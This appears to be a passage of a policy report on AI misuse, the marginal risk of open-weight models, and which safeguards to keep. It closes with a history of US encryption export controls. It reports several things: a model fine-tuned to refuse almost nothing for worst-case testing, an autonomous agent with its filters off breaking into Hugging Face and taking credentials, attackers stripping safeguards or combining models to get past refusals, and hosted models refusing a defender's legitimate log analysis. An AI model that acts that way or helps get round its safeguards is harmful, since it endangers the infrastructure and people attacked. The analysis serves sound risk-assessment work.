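All this assumes that access will spread. Toner argues that for a fixed capability it almost always will. She was responding to a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, which proposed to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists indefinitely by tracking advanced chips, securing model weights and building safeguards into models. She agrees with them that AI may soon make massively harmful attacks easier, that enough people would try one, and that society is not ready, but she disagrees that keeping the technology from spreading is the answer.

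Her argument rests on the falling cost of a given level of capability. Governments can find and count the enormous computing clusters that the best systems need, but a terrorist needs only a model good enough to help a novice attack, for example, a power grid. A similar model can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years after the first one appears. To keep denying access, governments must therefore watch more people and machines each year, and they will miss a growing number of them.

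Toner compares this with an imaginary world in which building a nuclear weapon takes less uranium every year. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. In reality, the amount needed has not fallen like this, which is partly why nuclear controls have lasted.

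Some supporters of open-weight AI conclude from this that governments should leave the models alone. Toner thinks they ignore the original problem, since the attacks will be just as harmful whether or not anyone could have prevented the spread. She proposes using the adaptation buffer to prepare. Governments could train the operators of critical infrastructure, help build the best models' abilities into widely used security software before attackers have similar models, and plan how the economy would recover from a major attack. She says she is not a security expert and offers these ideas only as a sketch.

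Suppose the programme that saves $400 million a year takes 18 months to set up, and the buffer lasts six months. Starting work when the capability first appears, rather than when it spreads, cuts the time people are exposed after it spreads from 18 months to 12 and so saves $200 million.

Toner supports two ways of lengthening the buffer. One is to delay the spread of dangerous capabilities for a limited time, for example by keeping the newest models private. The other is to predict those capabilities earlier, for example by testing how much a model helps beginners. Earlier prediction gives defenders more time without restricting anyone.

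She admits that the plan could fail if the buffer is too short or infrastructure is too hard to fix in time. Someone may also find a technique that makes models already in public hands much better at hacking, in which case there would be no buffer. She does not apply the argument to the risk that AI systems escape human control, where she is much less confident that societies could adapt.

### When the delay is only a few months

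The less time restrictions can delay access, the sooner defences have to be ready. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that the best AI is at most a few months ahead of what the public can use. This roughly fits the four to seven months that AISI measured for hacking. They conclude that resilience should be the urgent priority, although they accept that restricting the most advanced systems might help briefly.

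They also think restrictions are brittle. If a country relies on keeping a model secret, one leak or one cheaper training method can defeat the whole strategy, and the damage will be worse if nobody has prepared other defences. Resilience relies on many defences, which are unlikely to fail together.

Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay explains why most of these defences have to be outside the AI model. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether the purpose is marketing or fraud, so the model often has no basis for distinguishing them. An email filter can look for suspicious patterns across many messages, a browser can block the fake website an email links to, and an operating system can keep a stolen password from giving access to everything. None of these defences depends on which model wrote the email, so they work just as well after the model's weights have leaked.

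The paper's best historical evidence is from software security. Anyone has long been able to download fuzzers, programs that find flaws by feeding software huge numbers of unusual inputs, far faster than a person could. Attackers could use fuzzers too, but they became a standard tool for defenders, who have better access to their own systems. The paper acknowledges that the internet's early years were rough, with 15-year-olds able to bring down leading shopping sites, and it expects schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk this time. The history is therefore stronger evidence that defenders can eventually come out ahead than that they can do so in a few months.

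Governments have done little to build resilience, and Kapoor and Narayanan blame the way policy gets made, especially in the United States. Resilience needs new laws, money and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president can order a few AI companies to restrict their products without any of these. Restrictions are also appealing because they put the burden on the companies that create the risk. This may well explain the neglect, but it is also a problem for their own proposal, because a government that cannot organise resilience in normal times may not manage it in the few months after a dangerous capability appears.

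### Whether preparing weakens the will to prevent

Planning for a capability to spread could make people less willing to stop it spreading. In the early years of climate policy, many campaigners were reluctant to discuss adaptation because they similarly feared it would take the pressure off governments to cut emissions. Adaptation is now an ordinary part of climate policy, and Bernardi and colleagues cite an OECD estimate that it receives 27% of climate finance. Governments can evidently fund both, but we can't tell from this whether they would have cut emissions faster without funding adaptation.

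Bernardi and colleagues also worry that readers might take their paper as a reason to care less about controlling AI models. They call this their main concern about the paper and say that adaptation should not leave developers free to take risks. Özcan and colleagues insist that preparing for misuse is "not a concession to failure" and must reinforce governance rather than replace it.

The objection is weak for a capability that has already spread too far to recall, because refusing to prepare will not bring it back. The danger is that the defences will be used to justify releasing the next model. Suppose the defensive programme reduces the success rate to 2%, and the developer of a stronger model argues that society is now well enough protected for its release. If that model raises the success rate back to 10%, the expected harm returns to $500 million, and the public has paid for the programme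 without becoming any safer.

Z.ai, the company behind GLM-5.2, wrote the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) with the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI. The framework treats a release as unacceptable when the risk it creates exceeds what society can safely absorb. This test is sensible, but it means every improvement in resilience can become a reason to release something more dangerous. Developers could limit this problem by counting only defences that are already working, not promised ones, and testing them against the new model.

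Restrictions can also cause complacency. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that relying on them draws attention away from defences that would still work after a leak. There is little evidence on which effect is stronger.

### Who stays exposed

Resilience also differs greatly from place to place, so the same model can be tolerable in one society and too dangerous in another, as Tse and colleagues point out. But when a developer publishes weights, people everywhere can download them at once. A release that is safe enough for a rich country may therefore be too dangerous for a poorer one that had no say in it.

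Attackers can widen the gap by moving to easier targets. In the running example, suppose the 100 attempts after the leak are split equally between two countries, and only the richer one has cut the attackers' success rate to 2%. The richer country suffers one successful attack and the poorer one five, for a total harm of $300 million. If the attackers notice and all switch to the poorer country, they succeed ten times and the total returns to $500 million. The richer country's defences then protect it without reducing the total harm. Dollar totals can also understate the harm, because closing a hospital in a poor country may cost less but hurt patients just as much.

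The same can happen within a country. Murray and colleagues modelled ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a firm's files and demand payment. In their scenarios, AI greatly increased the number of successful attacks on small firms but only modestly increased the number on large firms.

Some of what makes a place resilient is hard to transfer elsewhere. *No Place to Hide*, a study of which places could best withstand global catastrophes, including pandemics and large cyberattacks, finds that good government and lower inequality are among the most common advantages. No country can develop these in the months before a capability spreads. The study also finds that nowhere is resilient to every kind of catastrophe, and that even Australia, the most resilient overall, would still depend on trade and cooperation.

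Rich countries may have little incentive to share what they build. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a researcher at the think tank RAND argues that countries that limit the damage from AI could overtake rivals that developed the technology first. If he is right, resilience is partly a competitive advantage. However, Jackson also expects some damage to spread through supply chains and shared infrastructure, which gives rich countries a selfish reason to help others.

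Open-weight models can help poorer countries defend themselves, because local experts can adapt and run them without relying on a foreign company. Tse and colleagues count this as a benefit of openness, but say that openness lowers overall risk only if defences improve and spread faster than attackers gain from the same models. That will be hardest where there are few security specialists.

The objection is a good reason not to treat resilience in rich countries as permission for risky releases. It does not show that adaptation is a mistake, since poorer countries would be no safer if everyone else were unprepared. A fix to widely used software can protect any country where people install it, whereas a backup generator protects one hospital. The objection is therefore also a reason to fund shared software early, along with help for places that are slow to install updates.

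## Deciding which remaining restrictions to keep

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and nobody can take them back. Anthropic and OpenAI kept models with similar or greater hacking ability on their own servers, where they could refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. Once a model with a dangerous capability is public, developers of other models with that capability have to decide whether to keep, loosen or drop their restrictions.

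Restrictions can still be useful after a capability becomes public, because some attackers who would use the restricted copy may be unable or unwilling to use the public one. But keeping every restriction by default is also unsafe, because restrictions hinder defenders. In July, hosted AI models refused to help Hugging Face, a company whose website stores and shares AI models, investigate a break-in.

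### What one more copy adds

The usual approach is to estimate *marginal risk*, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing substitutes. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a method for open-weight models. An assessor first names a threat and the people behind it, then describes how much of the harm already happens and what already protects against it. The assessor then estimates what the model adds and how easily new defences could counter the added risk, and states the assumptions behind the answer. A model's ability to describe dangerous pathogens accurately, for example, is weak evidence of marginal risk if the same facts are on Wikipedia. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete.

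They also tried the method on two threats. For automated searches for software flaws, they judged the marginal risk of open-weight models to be low. They knew of no attackers who had used the models successfully in this way, and they expected defenders to adopt the models much as security teams had adopted fuzzers. They warned that this judgement assumed no dramatic change in the balance between offence and defence. It dates from February 2024 and needs redoing now that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones at hacking.

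Kapoor and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about fake sexual images of real people. Photoshop had long made these possible, but open models tuned for the purpose let people with no skill make them. Because many image models can run on a phone, Kapoor and colleagues thought it was generally infeasible to stop the models from spreading, but they thought a crackdown on the versions tuned to make these images was feasible and justified. A narrow restriction can therefore be worth keeping after a general one has failed.

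OpenAI made this kind of comparison in August 2025, before it published gpt-oss-120b. Attackers can retrain an open-weight model, so testing only the version OpenAI planned to publish would have shown only part of the danger. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues therefore trained a version to refuse almost nothing and to be as good as they could make it at hacking and weapons-relevant biology tasks (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company wanted to know whether such a version would reach its "High" level of danger, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. In biology, "High" means that a model gives novices meaningful help creating a known biological threat.

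To judge the level of danger, the researchers compared the retrained model with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below High. On OpenAI's biology tests, the retrained model beat o3 on one, by a single point, and scored lower on the rest. It also scored below o3 on hacking puzzles, and neither model could complete an intrusion into a simulated network without hints.

To judge what releasing gpt-oss would add, Wallace and colleagues compared a retrained version with three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The retrained version was generally the best of the four at biology, and in outside tests with SecureBio it scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model. But on most of the biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model already did about as well as gpt-oss had before the retraining. The researchers concluded that the release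 might add a small amount of new biological capability, and OpenAI went ahead with it.

The comparison probably made gpt-oss look like more of an advance than it was, because OpenAI had not retrained the Chinese models in the same way. But most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for what an attacker would have to do, and some of the differences could have been due to chance.

### When every step looks small

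Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar ability without publishing comparable evaluations, according to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* The next developer to compare its model with the best public ones therefore had a slightly more dangerous baseline, and could release a model slightly more dangerous than that baseline.

Suppose a developer will publish a model only if it raises a novice's chance of completing a dangerous task by no more than 3 percentage points over the best public model. The chance with the best public model was 5% in 2023, and each new release adds 2 points. After five releases the chance is 15%, three times the original level, even though every release met the developer's limit.

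The steps come faster with more developers. The essay *Marginal risk is BS* gives the example of ten companies that each increase risk by 1% a month, which compounds to more than triple the risk over a year. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes judging each open-weight release against the previous one as a "slippery slope". Wallace and colleagues themselves warned that a series of releases could reach High without any clear jump.

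The standard reply is to measure from a fixed point. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, by Chen and Alaga, contrasts a fixed baseline, such as 2023 technology, with one that includes the most dangerous models already available. Developers' policies are inconsistent about which they use. In the example, a rule that allowed at most 5 points above the 2023 level would block the third release, which raises the chance to 11%. OpenAI in effect used both kinds of baseline for gpt-oss, because its High threshold stayed the same when rivals released models, while the comparison with the Chinese models changed with each release.

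But under a fixed baseline, if a rival with no such rule publishes an 11% model first, the cautious developer still can't publish its own 11% model, even though doing so would now add much less danger. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, worries that fixed standards could handicap developers whose competitors take fewer precautions.

A fixed baseline is better for deciding whether to be the first to publish a given level of capability, and for judging how much defence society now needs. A comparison with existing public models is better for deciding whether restricting an equivalent model still achieves anything. That comparison should include only models that people can already get. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that if developers also count what they expect their rivals to release, each can behave recklessly on the grounds that the others will.

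Even an equally capable copy can add risk. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of the thirteen AI organisations with published safety frameworks left some room to judge their own models against competitors'. For example, OpenAI's framework would let it weaken its safeguards if a rival released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change, stay more protective than the rival, and determine that overall risk would not meaningfully increase.

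That last condition is hard to meet. Williams and colleagues argue that the risk of misuse stays the same only if attackers know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. Attackers probably know about GLM-5.2, given the news coverage. Switching may be easy for criminals who used to buy stolen accounts or ways around a hosted model's safeguards. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quotes an analyst who expects them to download GLM-5.2 and build their own tools.

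Other public models are much harder to use. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026 but recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run it. An attacker could also combine models, using an open one for the steps that a hosted model refuses and a more capable hosted one for the steps that look innocent. Restricting the hosted model can still hinder this attacker.

### Whom a restriction delays

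A single figure for marginal risk doesn't show who gains from a release. Commey works out the gain for each group, starting from *substitute access*, meaning access to an equivalent capability by another route, such as theft, independent development or a rival's release.

In the model, sophisticated adversaries find substitutes at a rate λ_S and ordinary defenders at a rate λ_D. If a group's rate is λ, the chance that it still has no substitute after *t* years is e^(−λt). A release gives everyone access at once, so by that date it has made a difference only to a group that would otherwise still be waiting. If the capability is worth *q* to a group that has it, then:

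*expected capability added by release at time t = q × e^(−λt)*

Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders. Opportunistic attackers, who have little skill or money, may have no other route, which would make their rate close to zero.

| Group | Chance of a substitute within a year, without release | Added by release after one year | Added by release after two years |
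|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 61% | 0.39*q* | 0.15*q* |
| Defenders | 50% | 0.50*q* | 0.25*q* |
| Opportunistic attackers | about 0% | nearly *q* | nearly *q* |

Release therefore adds more capability to defenders than to the adversaries governments usually fear most, but it adds the most to opportunists. After one year, it has added 1.39*q* to attackers overall and only 0.50*q* to defenders. If a unit of capability does as much harm in any attacker's hands as it prevents in a defender's, release causes more harm than it prevents. To break even, defenders would have to prevent about 2.8 times as much harm with each unit as attackers cause.

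Now suppose the opportunists are so clumsy that they do only a tenth as much harm with it. The harmful side falls to 0.49*q*, and release becomes very slightly better, before counting any downside of being unable to recall the copies. So the answer can depend on how many opportunists there are and how much damage they can do, which Commey lists among the quantities that nobody has measured.

The defenders' advantage over sophisticated adversaries is also fragile. It depends on adversaries finding substitutes faster than defenders do. If adversaries find them at a rate of 0.2 a year and defenders at 1.5, release adds 0.82*q* to the adversaries after a year and only 0.22*q* to the defenders. The calculation behind the defenders' advantage also assumes that the capability is equally useful to both. In Commey's full baseline, it is worth 1.10 to adversaries and 0.95 to defenders, which shrinks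 the defenders' lead to 0.47 against 0.43.

Commey also assumes that each group finds substitutes independently and at a steady rate. This fits the present situation badly because it leaves out events that affect everyone at once. The publication of GLM-5.2 gave a substitute, on the same day, to every attacker and defender who could run it. For tasks that GLM-5.2 does well, those people no longer have to wait for a substitute, so restrictions on other models mainly affect people who cannot run GLM-5.2.

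Commey's full model adds the wider benefits of access, misuse by opportunists and the loss of the ability to recall a released AI model. Under its baseline assumptions, the best policy is to give selected defenders the AI model about 1.7 years before releasing it with safeguards. This is slightly better than immediate release with safeguards and clearly better than permanent restriction. The 1.7-year figure is not a guide to how long a real delay should be, because it is close to the two-year limit that Commey imposed. Permanent restriction was best in 18% of 2,048 combinations of assumptions, but in 8% when the range of assumptions was narrower and 32% when it was wider. These percentages depend on the range chosen, so they are not the odds that a policy is right.

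The model is more useful for the case where a dangerous adversary, such as a hostile state, already has an equivalent. Restricting another copy then does nothing to that adversary, so the developer has to weigh what defenders lose against the misuse by other people that the restriction prevents. Suppose publishing a model would let defenders prevent $80 million of harm a year but let opportunists do $50 million more, a net gain of $30 million a year. Suppose also that losing the power to recall the model would cost a one-off $100 million. At Commey's discount rate of 35% a year, that is equivalent to $35 million a year, which is more than the gain, so the developer should not publish.

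The developer could take a smaller step and relax the refusals on its own servers instead of publishing the weights. It could tighten them again next month, so this option avoids the one-off cost. With the same yearly benefits and harms, relaxing the refusals is worth $30 million a year, and more if the developer can check who the users are. Developers should therefore be more willing to loosen restrictions on a hosted model than to publish its weights.

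### Hugging Face's break-in

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of the company's systems and taken credentials. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its models had done this during an internal test and that it had switched off their safety filters for the test.

Hugging Face had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events to find out what the intruder had touched. Its staff first tried hosted frontier models, but the logs were full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face did not name the models, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, identifies them as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and, by its account,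 did in hours what would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the logs inside the company.

Commey worries about this pattern, in which a restriction delays the defender but not the attacker. The delay was short only because Z.ai had published an adequate substitute, GLM-5.2, the month before. For the single task of reading attack logs, the refusals delayed Hugging Face and protected nobody, since anyone with the hardware could have used GLM-5.2 to do it.

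The case does not show that hosted safeguards are useless, or that publishing stronger models would make companies safer. The attacker was a developer's own test system with its filters off, so the break-in does not show how well the filters stop ordinary criminals. Commey notes that nobody has repeated the investigation with different models or counted how often hosted models refuse such work. Hugging Face is also unusually well equipped to run a large model, and one reader commenting on the disclosure asked whether a firm with little hardware could do anything useful with a smaller one. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advised defenders to have their own model tested and ready before an attack.

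Siddharth Yadav of ORF Middle East, a think tank, goes further and argues that most countries should build their cyber defences on open models. Anthropic had offered Mythos 5, in effect Fable 5 without its safety filters, to about 150 approved organisations, but not to Hugging Face. OpenAI has since invited Hugging Face into a similar programme, but Yadav objects that this does nothing for the next victim, whom nobody can identify in advance. A hospital in Nairobi or Jakarta would have to rely on whatever tools were public.

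Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, calls this overstated in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. He argues that hospitals can't adapt as quickly as ransomware crews, which can change tactics in a week, and that the industry should not publish dangerous capabilities.

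Commey's basic formula doesn't account for Papadatos's point because it assumes that everyone can use a model on the day it comes out. If attackers need a week to put a new model to work and a hospital needs six months, the release helps only the attackers for about 25 weeks. When Commey adds delays like these, immediate release is better than a head start for selected defenders only if defenders in general start using the model sooner than sophisticated adversaries do. If Papadatos is right that attackers are faster, there is good reason not to publish the next, more capable model immediately.

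His argument is weaker when used to defend every restriction on today's hosted models. The crew can already download GLM-5.2, which refused none of the offensive hacking tasks SaferAI set. A hospital without suitable hardware depends on a hosted service, or on a contractor who uses one, more than Hugging Face did. When that service refuses to read the hospital's logs, the hospital falls further behind its attackers.

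### Keep, loosen or drop

A restriction is worth keeping while the harm it prevents by delaying the attackers who matter is greater than the harm it causes by delaying defenders. The comparison has to be of harm, not length of delay, because delaying a terrorist group by a month prevents more harm than delaying a prankster by a month. The attackers who matter are those who could do serious harm with the capability and have no other way to get it soon. They could be thousands of petty criminals, or a single state if only a state could use the capability. A restriction needs reviewing whenever a substitute appears for what it restricts.

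Restrictions also need to be decided separately for each capability, because a model that can replace a restricted one for one task may not be able to for another. GLM-5.2 could read Hugging Face's logs, but the best closed models are still well ahead of it at carrying out a long intrusion.

| Restriction | Attackers it still delays | Defenders it delays | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted models' refusal to read attack logs | Hardly any, since GLM-5.2 can do it | Incident responders, especially those without hardware | Loosen for verified responders |
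| Hosted models' refusal to carry out attacks | People who cannot or do not run an open model, or who want a better one | Security testers | Keep, with exceptions for verified testers |
| Secrecy of the weights of a more capable model | Everyone without an equivalent | Defenders who are not on the access list | Keep for now, and widen the list |
| Takedowns of image models tuned for sexual abuse | People who cannot tune a model themselves | Almost nobody | Keep |
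| Bans on a general-purpose model that is already widely copied | Casual users, for a while | Defenders who obey the ban | Usually drop, as the United States eventually did with most export controls on encryption |

Anderljung and Hazell's *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse* gives three conditions for restricting a capability that can help in close cases. A restriction is most justified when the possible harm is especially large, other measures do not work well enough alone, and the restriction can target misuse without blocking much legitimate work. These conditions favour keeping limits on help with biological weapons for longer than limits on help with phishing emails, which filters can catch.

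Targeting a restriction well often matters more than making it strict. Commey suggests an emergency mode in which identified responders can submit live attack material in an isolated workspace, with logs that nobody can secretly alter and a review afterwards. The provider would have to test whether an attacker with a responder's stolen password could get in. Removable safeguards are sometimes worth including in an open-weight model too. Experts will strip them out, but the safeguards may deter casual users, and they do little harm if they rarely obstruct honest work.

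Commey would reopen a decision when someone publishes comparable model weights abroad, when running a model becomes much cheaper, when people start removing its safeguards, or when defenders don't install the protections they promised. An annual review would often be too late, given that DeepSeek V4-Pro took five months to match a closed model on narrow hacking tasks, at a small fraction of the cost.

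Developers should not be the only judges of which restrictions to keep, because they have a financial stake in the answer. A company that sells hosted access profits from restriction even if it makes nobody safer, while one that publishes weights can gain users even as misuse harms other people. Before deciding, a developer could write down which attackers and defenders a restriction delays, by roughly how long, and what evidence would change its mind. Outsiders could then check the estimates when the next open-weight model is released.

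## How governments gave up export controls on cryptography

For most of the 1990s, an American company could sell encryption of any strength at home but needed a government licence to sell strong encryption abroad. Equally strong programs were already on computers around the world, and nobody could recall the copies. Even so, the government didn't drop most of the controls until January 2000. Weak ciphers made to satisfy them were still causing security problems in 2015.

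Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a string of bits, each a 0 or a 1, so a key of *n* bits has 2^n possible values. If the cipher has no other weakness, an eavesdropper has to try the keys one after another, and on average finds the right one about halfway through:

*average number of keys to try = 2^n ÷ 2 = 2^(n − 1)*

Each bit added to a key doubles the number of keys to search, because each shorter key can be extended with a 0 or a 1. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. A 56-bit key has 16 more bits, so the search takes 2^16, or 65,536, times as long. The longer key takes almost no extra computation to use.

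### Controls meant to buy time

American law treated encryption as a munition, so the State Department licensed exports, with advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. In 1992 the government agreed with the software industry to make it easier to export mass-market programs with 40-bit keys. A National Research Council committee later found no technical reason for choosing 40 bits and thought it was probably a political compromise (*Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*, 1996). The agreement also set a 512-bit limit on public keys, which two computers use to agree on a secret key before they exchange messages. Public keys have to be longer because mathematicians know faster ways to attack them than trying every value.

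The committee identified two purposes behind the controls. The first was to delay the spread and use of strong encryption. Senior intelligence officials accepted that they would eventually lose much of their ability to listen in, but they hoped to delay that loss by years. The second was to let the government inspect new products and influence their design, since companies had to show officials any product they wanted to export.

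Police and intelligence agencies feared they would no longer be able to read the messages of criminals and hostile governments. Software companies, which made about half their sales abroad, feared that foreign customers would turn to rivals with stronger products. Those customers needed protection from spies and thieves. In one case reported to the committee, intruders at a multinational's office in China copied papers and computer files. Encrypting the files would have limited the damage, but the export rules had made that difficult because a Chinese company owned the site.

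The controls also weakened security inside the United States, although the law did not limit encryption strength there. Netscape offered a strong version of its web browser in shops but a 40-bit version for download, because foreigners could download it too. Most Americans chose the download for convenience. Microsoft shipped one version of Windows NT worldwide with a 40-bit module, which American customers could replace but often would not.

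### PGP gets out

In June 1991, a free encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy, or PGP, appeared on Usenet, an early network of online discussion groups. Its creator, Phil Zimmermann, had no funding, staff or company. According to Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *Phil Zimmermann* (2002), PGP spread around the world and became the most widely used email encryption software. Meanwhile, federal prosecutors spent three years investigating whether its spread had broken export law.

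Prosecutors closed their investigation of Zimmermann in January 1996 without charging anyone or explaining why. In *News Release*, Zimmermann's lawyer, Dubois (1996), warned supporters that exporting encryption software was still illegal. He suggested that the government might have feared losing in court, where a judge could have ruled that posting a program online was not an export, or that the law was unconstitutional. A conviction might have deterred other programmers, but it would not have removed the copies of PGP already abroad.

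The controls still had an effect after PGP spread abroad. The National Research Council pointed out that a separate encryption program takes effort to use, and that large companies prefer products from reputable sellers. Very few foreign firms sold word processors, browsers or other everyday software with encryption built in. American firms dominated that market, so weakening the encryption in their exports left a lot of foreign traffic readable. The committee concluded that the controls had a "nontrivial impact" in slowing the use of encryption worldwide. It also noted that Americans rarely used encryption either, though they were free to, so some of the delay was due to indifference.

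The controls were probably least effective against the most important targets. Major powers designed their own ciphers, and the committee noted an argument that hostile states were the most likely to pirate American software. The rules mostly delayed encryption for people who would use it only if it was on by default. Their messages could still be useful to an intelligence agency, since people who are careless about security can also know secrets, but leaving those messages readable exposed millions of ordinary users to anyone else who could break a 40-bit key.

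### Breaking keys in public

By the mid-1990s, even students could recover a 40-bit key. In the summer of 1995, Damien Doligez, at the French research institute INRIA, recovered the 40-bit key protecting a made-up order to Netscape's online shop. It took eight days on about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers. The following January, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recovered a 40-bit key in eight days on one $83,000 machine.

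A year later RSA Data Security, a company that sold encryption, offered prizes for breaking keys of several lengths. Goldberg (1997), a graduate student at Berkeley, announced in *Last nail for US crypto export policy?* that he had found the 40-bit key in just under three and a half hours. The decoded message read, "This is why you should use a longer key." He used about 250 of the university's idle machines for the search.

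Goldberg's machines tested 100 billion keys an hour. At that speed they would have taken about 41 years on average to find a 56-bit key, the length used in the Data Encryption Standard (DES). The American government had adopted DES for its own unclassified data in 1977. In 1996 the National Research Council had recommended that companies should be able to export DES easily. It expected DES to be good enough for most purposes for another decade, because only very well-funded organisations could search so many keys.

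That forecast proved wrong two years later, in July 1998, when the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, announced that it had built a machine to break DES. Building it took less than a year and cost under $250,000. The machine was an ordinary personal computer connected to a large array of custom chips. It tested 88 billion keys a second and found the key in RSA's latest challenge in 56 hours.

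The 56-hour time was partly luck. The computer scientist Richard Clayton records in *Brute force attacks on cryptographic keys* that the machine had tried only 24.8% of the possible keys when it found the right one. Dr. Dobb's Journal's *The Current State of DES* (1998) gives an average of 4.5 days and a cost of $220,000. Even at that average, a small charity could now read a message that officials had said would take a multimillion-dollar network of computers months to crack.

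| Date | Key length | Who searched | Time | Share of keys searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 1995 | 40 bits | Doligez, with about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers | 8 days | Just over half |
| January 1997 | 40 bits | Goldberg, with about 250 machines | 3.5 hours | About a third |
| 1997 | 56 bits (DES) | Volunteers with up to 14,000 machines in a day | About 90 days | 52% |
| Early 1998 | 56 bits (DES) | Volunteers coordinated over the internet | 39 days | 88% |
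| July 1998 | 56 bits (DES) | The foundation's machine | 56 hours | 25% |
| January 1999 | 56 bits (DES) | The machine and volunteers together | 22 hours | 22% |

The same machine would take about six seconds on average to find a 40-bit key, but about 60 billion billion years to find a 128-bit key. Encryption with long keys was therefore as safe as before, and only the short-key encryption that the rules favoured was failing.

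A fixed legal limit was bound to fail in this way. The National Research Council assumed that computers double in speed every 18 months for the same price, with each doubling removing the equivalent of one bit of a cipher's protection. It advised the government to raise its limit regularly. Regulators could include a review date in any rule that sets a technical threshold.

### Counting foreign products

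Critics of the controls also tried to show that foreigners could buy strong encryption elsewhere. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export*, counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 eighteen months earlier. At least 167 used ciphers stronger than DES. The researchers judged the foreign products about as good, on average, as American ones.

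Americans for Computer Privacy, which campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the survey. The number of products is weak evidence of how many people used them, and quality was also hard to judge from a list. When the National Research Council's committee read brochures from an earlier stage of the survey, it found some foreign products with serious flaws. One British product accepted a one-character key, which makes the strength of the cipher irrelevant. But the committee had no reason to think comparable American products were better.

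The German firm Brokat is more direct evidence of commercial harm. Hoffman and colleagues quote a presidential advisory group as saying that it "scarcely existed" in 1994. Brokat broke into internet banking by offering stronger encryption than German banks could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. By 1998 it had half of the European market, and encryption made up a tenth or less of its revenue. The controls had helped to create a competitor in a much larger business than encryption, and American officials could not inspect its products before sale.

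### How the government backed down

Officials gave up the controls slowly because they found another use for them. In October 1996 the Clinton administration announced that it would move commercial encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List to the Commerce Control* (1996) put the move into effect that December. Companies could then export 56-bit products, but only if they promised to develop *key recovery* within two years. Under key recovery, a third party keeps a spare key that police can obtain with legal authority. The administration had no power to require key recovery at home. Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* explains that officials used export licences as leverage instead, because few companies wanted to build separate domestic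 and export versions of a product.

An agency can keep a restriction in this way after its original purpose has faded, because it wants something to bargain with. An advisory group quoted by Hoffman and colleagues said that rival companies and some governments told foreign customers that all American encryption had a back door.

In 1998 the administration dropped the key recovery condition for 56-bit products. By then DES was no longer much of a concession.

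Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, also challenged the controls in court. He argued that having to ask for a licence violated his freedom of speech. On 6 May 1999, two of three Ninth Circuit judges agreed with him in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. They held that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is a way for cryptographers to express ideas. The government therefore needed strict safeguards if it required permission before publication, but its rules set no firm deadlines and gave applicants no right to challenge a refusal in court. The dissenting judge thought source code was mainly a working tool, which most people use to protect messages rather than to discuss mathematics.

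The rules had already produced odd results. The State Department let Philip Karn export a book of encryption source code but not a disk with the same code, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. The Electronic Frontier Foundation published its chip designs only on paper because of this distinction. A foreign reader could scan or type in the pages, so the rule delayed an adversary by a few days at most.

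The court withdrew its opinion in Bernstein's favor on 30 September 1999 so that a larger panel could rehear the case (Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999)). The administration had announced a new policy two weeks earlier, and the larger panel never ruled. In February 2000 the Commerce Department told Bernstein that he could post his code.

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) put the new policy into effect on 14 January 2000. After a technical review, companies could export encryption with keys of any length to any non-government customer, and they could sell retail products to governments too. Programmers could post open source code online without a review, as long as they sent the bureau a copy or the web address. The government kept its embargo on seven countries it accused of supporting terrorism. It also still required some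 reporting after sales, and licences for selling specialised products to foreign governments.

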